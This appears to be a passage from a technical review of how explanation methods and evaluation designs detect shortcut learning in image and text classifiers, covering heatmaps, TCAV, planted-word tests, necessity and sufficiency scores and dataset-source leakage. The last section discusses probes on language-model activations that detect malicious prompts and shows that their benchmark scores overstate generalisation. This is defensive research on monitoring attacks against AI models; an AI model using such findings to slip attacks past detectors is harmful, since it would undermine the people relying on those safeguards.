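spurious score = P(predicted class is j with the cue added | predicted class was not j without it)

Classifiers above 0.85 counted as reliant on the cue. Classifiers below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as clean.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution gives each pixel a score, and the study used four gradient-based methods for this, including integrated gradients. For concept activation, a user chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects examples of it. The study used TCAV, which finds a direction for the concept in the model's activations and measures how sensitive a class's score is to that direction. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the classifier's error on a given test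 image.

For feature attribution, the researchers measured how similar heatmaps were on an index where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. On tagged hand X-rays, heatmaps from classifiers that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were 0.13 to 0.21. The methods therefore found a visible cue fairly well but missed a diffuse one, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

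The heatmaps also highlighted tags that the classifiers did not use. Heatmaps from clean classifiers on tagged hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map. On dog photographs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.71 to 0.88 for classifiers that did use the tag. With plain gradients, the clean dog classifiers came slightly closer to the ideal map than the reliant ones did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag would therefore have been weak evidence that the dog classifier relied on it.

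To imitate a developer who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of reliant and clean classifiers on images without it. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the problem. The scores alone don't clearly support this, since 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so those heatmaps did differ. But a developer with one classifier has no clean copy to compare it with, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't identify its cause.

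TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between classifiers that relied on a shortcut and clean ones. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so the user doesn't have to guess which concepts to test. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

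Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about TCAV, again using images, in *Hide and Seek*. They hid each concept in a set of images and measured how much the classifier's output changed. TCAV's scores had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.32 with these changes. Their own method also works by hiding concepts, so the comparison may favour it.

Training-point ranking worked if the test image contained the cue. In that case, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the classifier relied on it. But more of them also came from the test image's own class, which is a common sign of a good explanation. A user who checked only their class could trust a defective classifier more.

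Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). They told only one group about the possible cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean classifier, not told | Clean classifier, told | Reliant classifier, not told | Reliant classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
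| none | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant classifier. Among people who weren't told about the cues, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the clean classifier a median rating of 4 and the reliant one a 3, while those who saw no explanations gave both a 4. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the reliant classifier.

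### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain information about an unknown cue even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relied on a cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is the second classifier's accuracy on explanations from models that are new to it, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

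The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models. They used 70 of each to train the reader and the other 30 to test it. The scores across the three cues were:

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (shapes in 3D scenes) |
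|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The reader could often identify a model that relied on the cue, even from heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class never paired with it. On 3dshapes, its accuracy on such images was still at least 98% with integrated gradients. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use, though they did not test this on people.

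The score has a basis in information theory. If the reader is good enough, its average loss in bits is approximately

loss ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from reliant models and those from clean ones. If the two sets of explanations have the same distribution, D is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, the same as for a coin flip. If they never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. In practice the readers were seldom good enough for the approximation to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

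Accuracy has a clear baseline for uninformative heatmaps, but the similarity measures do not. On heatmaps of pure noise, the reader's accuracy was 0.51, while the measure that Adebayo and colleagues use for known cues was 0.965, close to its maximum of 1. Adebayo and colleagues report similarities near zero for pairs of random images, so the measure probably depends a lot on how the heatmaps are prepared. This makes their heatmap figures harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the ratings in their user study.

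The two papers mostly answer different questions. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person with one classifier and no hint would notice a problem. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a reader could recognise a model's reliance on a cue after training on 140 models, half of which relied on that same cue. A developer who could assemble such a training set would already know the cue. Cardozo and colleagues' result suggests that automatic tools could extract more information from explanations than people do. A stricter test would train the reader on some cues and try it on others.

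### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue in text:

- **Single token:** one special word determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the special word determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two special words determines the label.

The two-word types matter because real shortcuts often span several words. In a rating such as "3 out of 10", the "3" doesn't convey the score on its own or in a different order.

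The researchers planted each cue in sentences from film reviews, in full film reviews about ten times as long, and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. All the classifiers trained with a cue scored at least 99.7% on texts labelled according to that cue, and all those trained without one scored 50%.

For a cue of k words, the main measure is

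precision = average of (cue words among the k highest-scoring words) ÷ k

A precision of 0.5 on a two-word cue can mean the method always finds one word and misses the other. The table gives the range over the three datasets for one version of each method.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
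| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

Gradient length is the size of the gradient for a word's embedding. It was clearly the best method for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it is always positive and so can't show which label a word favours. For the LSTM, it usually found only one word of a two-word cue. On single words, gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding, went from worst on BERT to perfect on the LSTM. A developer therefore can't assume that a method validated on one type of network will work on another, or that a method that finds single words will also find pairs.

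Small technical choices had large effects on precision. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study found planted words only 12 to 13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT, using the padding token as the baseline instead of the mask token cut precision on ordered pairs from 0.47–0.71 to 0.14–0.27. These figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

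A method with higher precision can also require a reader to search through more words. For the LSTM on ordered pairs in toxic comments, the averaged gradient had a precision of 0.60, compared with 0.56 for gradient length. But to see both cue words, a reader would have had to go through 21 words on average with the averaged gradient and 13 with gradient length.

These cues were also unusually easy because they always determined the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens object that earlier tests covered only such extreme cases, and they build a dataset with milder cues whose effect on the outcome is known. They also warn against looking for shortcuts with attention scores alone, since redundant information can distort them. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varies cue strength with a parameter between 0 and 1 and extends the cues to writing style and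 concepts. One of its cues adds "honestly" to positive reviews, and a variant alternates between synonyms such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking". To see that variant's full effect, a developer would have to add up the synonyms' scores. A cue based on style may have no particular word to highlight.

### False alarms from position, word type and salience

The precision figures come from tests on classifiers trained with a planted cue. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) examined what attribution methods highlight when there is no cue. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, and the classifiers performed at chance level. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest in each test sequence, over ten training runs. An unbiased method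 should choose all 20 positions about equally often.

Plain gradients were furthest from an even spread. On sequences of full stops and commas, their distance from it was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance would be about 0.45 if half of the top scores fell on one position and the rest were spread evenly. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients depended less on position (0.16) but tended to give the top score to full stops rather than commas.

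Newer models did not eliminate the bias. Averaged over the six methods, position bias was lower for ModernBERT than for BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and the same on the third, but bias towards particular tokens was higher on all three. Two standard faithfulness checks, which measure how the probability of the correct label changes when words are removed, gave scores close to zero for every method and so did not reveal the bias. With random labels, increases and decreases in this probability would cancel out anyway.

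The biases seem to be milder when the text contains a real signal. In a second experiment, classifiers learned to recognise causal statements, with F1 scores above 0.98. The researchers tested each three-sentence text in all six sentence orders, so no position should have had an advantage. BERT's explanations still favoured the last sentence slightly, especially in texts without causal statements.

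The attribution methods may not have caused all of this position bias. A network trained on random labels may be more sensitive to its first token, and a high score there would then be faithful. The methods disagreed about the same classifiers, which suggests that they contribute to the bias, though they also measure somewhat different things. Either way, a high score for the first word or for a full stop is weak evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut. This is a problem for BERT because the gradient methods that were best at finding planted words belong to the same family as the most position-biased method here.

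Clean classifiers trained on real images show a stronger version of the problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first classifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label, so it had clearly used the watermark.

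The heatmaps barely reflected this. In all three settings, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about average importance when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in these scores. In a comparison of the first two settings, whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2 to 3%. The watermark scored highest for classifiers trained on images without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which uses no classifier, produced similar maps.

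Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience affects the scores more than what the classifier learned does. They also reversed the number coding so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. The pictures looked the same, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than it had without a watermark.

The conclusion may be slightly too strong, for two reasons. A watermark can affect a classifier that never learned to associate it with dogs. The AUC of the classifiers trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so explanations that gave the watermark some importance may have been faithful. The researchers also discarded the sign of each score, which could have shown whether the watermark pushed the prediction towards "dog". Still, a developer who took a highlighted watermark as proof of a learned shortcut would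 have been wrong in two of the three settings.

Words have no brightness, so the result doesn't transfer directly to text. But methods that multiply gradients by embeddings could have a similar problem, because words with large embeddings might get large scores regardless of what the classifier learned.

### Finding a suspected cue and noticing an unexpected one

The text experiments test whether a method ranks a cue highly when the researcher already knows which words to look for. They don't show whether someone without that knowledge would notice the cue. A word like "zeroa" would stand out, but a real shortcut can be an ordinary word that looks relevant. In a hostile comment about gay people, a high score for "gay" might seem sensible.

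A person also has to see a text that contains a cue to notice it. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, about one training text in six contained the planted cue. If a real cue occurs in 1% of texts, someone who reads explanations of 50 random texts has a 61% chance of never encountering it (0.99⁵⁰). Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected cue by explaining inputs that contain it, for the class that it favours, but this assumes that the cue is already known.

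Averaging scores over a dataset helps with rare cues, because a cue found in 1% of 10,000 texts still appears in 100 of them. Filippova and Ebert recommend averaging for finding patterns more automatically. It doesn't remove false alarms, since a method that scores full stops highly in every text will also score them highly on average. To detect such biases, one could train the same model on the same texts with shuffled labels and see which words still rank highly.

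A developer who suspects that a word is a shortcut can test it without an attribution method by inserting it into texts that the classifier labels harmless, much as Ebert and colleagues did, and computing the spurious score. The added word may change what a text means, so someone has to check that the original label still fits.

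## Finding reliance on a few words and phrases

Developers usually rank all words by average attribution to find possible shortcuts worth testing. The ranking also shows whether a few words account for most of the total attribution.

### Measuring concentration

Let aⱼ be the mean absolute attribution of word j over a dataset. Dividing by the total gives each word's share, and the shares give an effective number of patterns:

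pⱼ = aⱼ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

The effective number is m when m words have equal shares, so it is 1 when one word has the whole total. Shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 have squares that sum to 0.42, which gives an effective number of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The scores are about as concentrated as if the classifier relied equally on two or three words.

Ecologists use this general diversity statistic to count species. It is used here only for illustration, and there is no accepted threshold at which a classifier counts as defective.

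The result also depends on what counts as one pattern. If the share of 0.6 belongs to six spellings of "idiot" with 0.1 each, counting them separately raises the effective number from 2.4 to 8.3. A low number is therefore more informative than a high one, which may only result from counting equivalent words separately.

A dataset-wide figure can also miss concentration within texts. If a different word determines the classification of each of 1,000 texts, the effective number is 1,000 for the dataset but 1 for every text, so both are worth calculating.

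Relying on a few words is appropriate for some classifiers, such as a filter for a handful of slurs. The next step is to check how the top words relate to the labels, starting with the training data.

### Testing whether a word is skewed towards a label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple test for this. Let n be the number of texts that contain a word, p̂ the share of those texts with a given label, and p₀ the share expected if the word had no connection to the label. Then

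z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose a word occurs in 200 texts, 150 of them positive, in data with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Then p̂ is 0.75, p₀ is 0.5 and z is about 7.1. If the word occurred in only 20 texts, 15 of them positive, z would be 2.2. Some words will reach 2.2 by chance when a developer tests thousands of them. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a strict correction for the 28,000 words in their main dataset, which gives a z threshold of about 5.

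A word can have a large z even if its connection to a label is weak. A word that occurs in 20,000 texts passes this threshold if just 51.8% of them are positive. The main dataset, SNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words with the highest z for "neither" were "for" and "to".

Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't remove a skew. In Gardner and colleagues' simple model, collectors discard some of the negative texts that contain a word such as "amazing". If they discard half, 67% of the remaining texts with "amazing" will be positive, however large the collection becomes. But z grows with the square root of n, so larger datasets have more words that fail the test.

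Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that every such correlation is spurious in a task meant to test language understanding, because a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by the word "amazing" alone. But they accept that using the word helps a system that only has to sort film reviews. So for most developers, a high z only identifies a word to investigate.

### Checking whether the classifier uses the word

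The word-label test uses only the training data, so it can't show whether a classifier relies on a word. A word can be heavily skewed toward one label and still have no effect on the model, perhaps because the model learned a better cue.

To test whether skewed words affected a model trained on SNLI, Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was 14.7 percentage points higher on the high-z words for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues warn that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

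Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test words and patterns in full sentences. In MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with "never" as for pairs without it. Their procedure then checks whether a model trained on MNLI depends on patterns like this:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
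2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. A screening step keeps a pattern only if the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts that have the pattern but a different correct label.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms the removal, a second language model checks the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the probability of the associated label falls.

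Of the ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, used six. Some patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. The counts may be a little high because the rewriting step removes several patterns at once when a text contains more than one, so the effect of one pattern could be attributed to another.

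Words that are useful to one model may also matter little to another. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, deleted the words that most helped a simple linear classifier sort news articles by topic. A large language model still sorted 84.8% of the articles correctly, compared with 85.4% after random deletions. This doesn't prove that the language model ignored the deleted words when they were present, since an article about football has other words that reveal its topic.

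### Necessity and sufficiency

Even when a classifier does use a word, a single score for that word doesn't show whether the word is enough on its own to get a text flagged. One classifier might flag a text only if it contains both "hate" and "women", while another flags a text containing either. Both flag "I hate women", and if the output is 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged, both words have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both classifiers. But only the second classifier will flag "I admire these women".

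Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, replace the single score with two:

- **Necessity** is how often the prediction changes when the word is replaced.
- **Sufficiency** is how often the prediction stays the same when the word remains and other words are replaced.

In "I hate women", a good hate-speech detector should give "women" fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should give the word low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

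To calculate the scores, the researchers mask random sets of words and have a language model fill each gap with one to seven words. They make enough versions to replace each word about 100 times. Filling the gaps avoids running the classifier on texts full of placeholders, but the replacements were of mixed quality.

The researchers trained the gap-filling model only on harmless texts. A model trained on harmful texts as well might fill the gaps around "Muslims" with something hateful. The classifier would then be right to flag the result, but the word alone would wrongly seem enough to trigger the flag.

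The researchers applied the method to six BERT classifiers trained on three datasets, with one classifier per dataset for hate speech and one for abuse in general. The texts came from HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences. The researchers calculated sufficiency on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims, then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I love [group]".

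| Training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

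High sufficiency on hateful sentences was associated with many false alarms on harmless ones. The association is useful because the sufficiency scores came only from sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly. The sentences are short and built from templates, so the association may be weaker in ordinary posts.

For the Founta hate classifier, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much". When "Muslims" replaced "women", the prediction depended little on "disgust", whose necessity fell to 0.2, while the sufficiency of the group's name rose from 0.3 to 1.

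Low necessity indicates a different error, in which the classifier reacts to hostile language regardless of its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both group names (0.54 and 0.65). It flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while no other classifier flagged more than 14%. It also flagged 72% of insults against individuals. HateCheck counts the flagged insults as errors because they aren't hate speech, but a classifier trained to detect abuse should flag them.

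The connection was less consistent for necessity than for sufficiency. The Davidson hate classifier had a necessity of only 0.58 for "women", but it flagged just 2% of complaints about objects.

SHAP and LIME missed some of these differences. The Founta abuse classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson abuse classifier flagged 22%, but their average SHAP scores for "Muslims" were nearly the same, at 0.39 and 0.37. LIME gave "Muslims" an average score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, even though that classifier also flagged 78% of the sentences.

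### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Word scores describe only the text being classified, so they don't show where the classifier learned a pattern, and they can't highlight a cue that the text lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives an example with images. If nearly all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a classifier may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. The missing grass helps explain the error, but a heatmap of the desert picture can't highlight it.

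The remedy is to find the training examples that most influenced the prediction and then score the parts of those examples. Bacha and George measure influence with

influence = cos(g_train, g_test)

where g is the gradient of the classifier's error on an example with respect to the model's internal numbers. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the error on the training example also reduces it on the test example. The gradient of this influence with respect to the training example then shows which parts of it mattered.

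Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues had already applied the idea to text in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). One version of their method takes the 10% of training texts with the highest influence and the 10% with the lowest, finds the top-scoring word in each text, and lists the most frequent of these words.

They tried it on ratings in IMDB film reviews. They first confirmed that their classifier used the ratings. Reversing a rating, for example from 1 to 9, changed the predicted label in 34% of 100 test reviews, while deleting it changed the label in only 9%. They then counted how often the five top words included a number from 1 to 10. With integrated gradients on the test review, this happened for 78% of reviews. With six combinations of word scores and training examples, it happened for between 48% and 99%, so combining the two can improve the result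 a lot or make it worse.

The IMDB result also suggests that a classifier can have shortcuts even when an automated search finds none. Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that their sentiment classifiers used, though IMDB was one of their two sentiment datasets. Their language model may never have proposed ratings as a pattern, or ratings may have been too rare to pass the tests. Their method also removes patterns instead of reversing them, and removal had a much smaller effect than reversal in the IMDB result.

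Training examples are especially useful for finding patterns that aren't tied to a particular word. Classifiers trained on MNLI often assume that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. In the test pairs for this shortcut, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so highlighting words reveals little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether the top word in an influential training pair occurred in both of its sentences. It did in 38 to 81% of cases, depending on the combination, compared with 17% for random words. The combination that reached 81% had found only 53% of the film ratings, so a good result on one shortcut doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

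A classifier can also use a fixed phrase as a shortcut. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the most influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" The researchers changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but the classifier changed only 23% of its answers.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found nothing unusual when they read whole influential tweets from a set labelled for hate speech and offensive language. When they added word scores, they got a list that included "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". They then masked each word in the tweets that contained it and counted how many predictions changed. Masking "white" changed 33%, "you" 14%, "@" 11% and "!" 8%, compared with 2% for random words. They treat all of these as irrelevant to toxicity. This is convincing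 for "@", but "white trash" is an insult, so some of the changes for "white" may be justified.

The method also helped people find planted cues in a small study. Nine graduate students looked at reviews that a classifier had got wrong and tried to identify words that had been made to predict the label in training. They identified 47% of these words with the combined method, 32% with integrated gradients and 4% with whole training texts. With so few participants, the gap between 47% and 32% could be due to chance.

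The main practical difficulty is choosing which predictions to trace. The researchers already knew about the rating shortcut, so they used only IMDB test reviews that contained a rating. Errors on texts from a new source are a reasonable place to start looking for an unknown shortcut.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) traces reliance to stages of training instead of individual examples. It uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The researchers divided training into ten stages, estimated how much each stage contributed to predicting the group mentioned, and retrained the model without the stages that had the strongest effects. They report that this can locate the origin of a spurious correlation. But each stage contains many texts, so someone still has to find the words or comments responsible.

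### Automated checks of important words

Reading explanations takes time, so researchers have tried to automate checking whether a classifier's important words make sense. TOKI, a method by Nguyen Tung and colleagues, tests whether those words are related to the predicted label.

TOKI collects the important words from correct predictions on the training texts and groups them by meaning, using numerical representations of words. The words in groups close in meaning to a label's name become that label's keywords. For a new prediction, each important word counts as related if the most similar word in the collection is a keyword, and as unrelated otherwise. The prediction passes if the total score of the related words is at least as high as that of the unrelated words.

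For about 8,000 correct predictions, the researchers compared TOKI's verdicts with labels based on human judgements or annotations. They also tried a simple alternative that rejects any prediction made with less than 90% confidence. The table shows the results with LIME explanations, along with the accuracy of a check that accepts every prediction.

| Texts | Implausible predictions | TOKI's accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything | Implausible predictions caught by TOKI | Caught by low confidence |
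|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews and newsgroup posts | 13% | 93% | 87% | 64% | 34% |
| posts about mental health | 38% | 88% | 62% | 78% | 73% |
| hate speech | 9% | 93% | 91% | 66% | 61% |
| software issue reports | 2% | 96% | 98% | 69% | 20% |
| six general datasets | 8% | 92% | 92% | 74% | 11% |

TOKI caught more implausible predictions than the confidence rule in every row, though sometimes only slightly more. Its high accuracy is less impressive because most predictions were plausible. On the software reports, accepting every prediction would have been more accurate than using TOKI, which caught about 31 of the 45 implausible predictions but also rejected about 81 plausible ones, so most of its warnings were false alarms. The paper's abstract claims 142% higher accuracy than the confidence rule, but the largest relative gain in any row is 46%.

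Accuracy also depended heavily on the explanation method. On hate speech, it was 93% with LIME, 86% with word deletion and 68% with gradients. LIME was much slower, taking more than two minutes per prediction on a laptop.

A more basic limitation is that TOKI tests plausibility, so it may miss a shortcut that looks relevant. For example, the word "Muslims" is obviously related to the subject of hate speech, yet five of the six classifiers that Balkır and colleagues tested treated it as close to sufficient.

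### Odd words can be valid evidence

The opposite mistake is to reject a word because its association with a label looks wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple linear classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews per category. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review. Customers expect a part to fit and rarely mention it when it does, so the word mostly appears when a part didn't fit. "Problems" predicted a positive review, probably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems.

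These classifiers had F1 scores of at least 0.90 on 10,000 further reviews from the same category, so they had not simply memorised chance patterns in the training data. But the scores measure each classifier as a whole, so to check the word "fit", a developer can count how many of the test reviews containing it are negative.

Qu and colleagues then tested ways of explaining such words to 300 people. Participants could correctly judge which label a word predicted from a pie chart of the positive and negative training reviews containing it. But those who saw only the chart didn't find it understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Example reviews and common phrases helped participants work out why the word was predictive, and they did best when they saw the chart with one of these.

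The same label counts and examples would help a developer decide what to do about a surprising word. The counts show whether the word is predictive, and the examples suggest whether the reason it is predictive will still apply in other data. For "fit", that reason depends on what customers take for granted about car parts. People might well praise a good fit in clothing reviews, so the developer would have to count the labels again for those reviews.

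## Finding reliance on the source of the training data

Developers often pool several datasets so that a classifier trains on more kinds of text. Each dataset has its own typical formatting, length and topics, which can reveal where a text came from. If one dataset contains only harmless emails and another only abusive posts, a classifier can label both correctly just by recognising emails. It is then using the source as a shortcut, and a ranking may not contain any single word that stands out.

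### What the source alone can predict

In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this problem in detectors of malicious prompts, which are inputs that try to make a language model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. The detectors were linear probes on language model activations. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in how detectors compare, but the results discussed here mostly show weaknesses in Fomin's own probes.

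The collection has 18 public datasets and about 105,000 texts, 47% of which are malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets for the main tests, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious texts, five contain only benign ones and six contain both.

These counts are enough to work out how well a classifier could do from the source alone, by giving every text the more common label in its dataset:

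source-only accuracy = (texts with their dataset's more common label) ÷ (all texts)

A dataset of 10,000 benign emails adds 10,000 correct answers, and a dataset of 5,000 texts, 40% of them malicious, adds 3,000. The rule is right about 90% of the time across all 17 datasets. Ranking the texts by the share of malicious texts in their dataset gives an AUC of 0.97. A probe could therefore score very well on this collection without learning anything about attacks.

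Researchers in medical imaging have made similar calculations. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems Combining Convolutional Neural Networks* classifies ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Predicting the class from an image's source alone would give 79.35% accuracy, and five of the eleven networks in the study did worse. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* compares two models for detecting ADHD. One used brain scans and was right 67.4% of the time, while the other used only where each scan was made and was right 66.0% of the time.

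When the source-only score is high, accuracy on the pooled data can't show whether a classifier uses the source. The score itself can't show this either, just as a word's skew doesn't show that a classifier uses the word.

The classifier must also be able to recognise the source. To test this, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The information needed for the shortcut was therefore easily available to the probes.

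### Holding out whole datasets

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a developer shuffles the texts, divides them into five parts and, for each part, trains a classifier on the other four and tests it on that part. Like any random split, this puts texts from every source in both the training and test sets.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation avoids this. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset in turn. Researchers had already used the approach in other fields, and Fomin applied it to malicious prompts. The table compares the two kinds of evaluation for probes on four open language models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

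| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the probe ranked a benign text above a malicious one in about 1 in 250 pairs in cross-validation and about 1 in 11 when whole datasets were held out. The last gap in the table differs slightly from the actual difference between the AUCs beside it, which is 16.9 points.

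Official test sets revealed the problem no better than cross-validation did. Six of the datasets come with official test texts, on which the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997. When Fomin left each of these datasets out of training, accuracy on it was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower than on its official test texts. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small gaps could be due to chance.

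Datasets with only one label make the shortcut easy, but they don't account for the whole gap. The gap still averaged 12.5 points in five datasets with a reasonable number of both malicious and benign texts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar pattern in chest X-rays, with an AUC of 1.00 on images from familiar sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from new ones. When the images for both labels came from the same hospital system, the gap narrowed but remained large, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.63.

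A gap can also have causes other than recognition of the source. Holding out a dataset removes its content from the training data as well as its formatting. If the other datasets contain no attacks of the same kind, the probe may fail because it has never seen such attacks, rather than because it learned a shortcut. The gap may also arise because the datasets define "malicious" differently.

Fomin provides some evidence on missing content by holding out whole categories of text, such as all the datasets of one type of attack, which lowered the AUC by a further 2.8 points. Related datasets had therefore helped the probes somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original gap was due to missing content.

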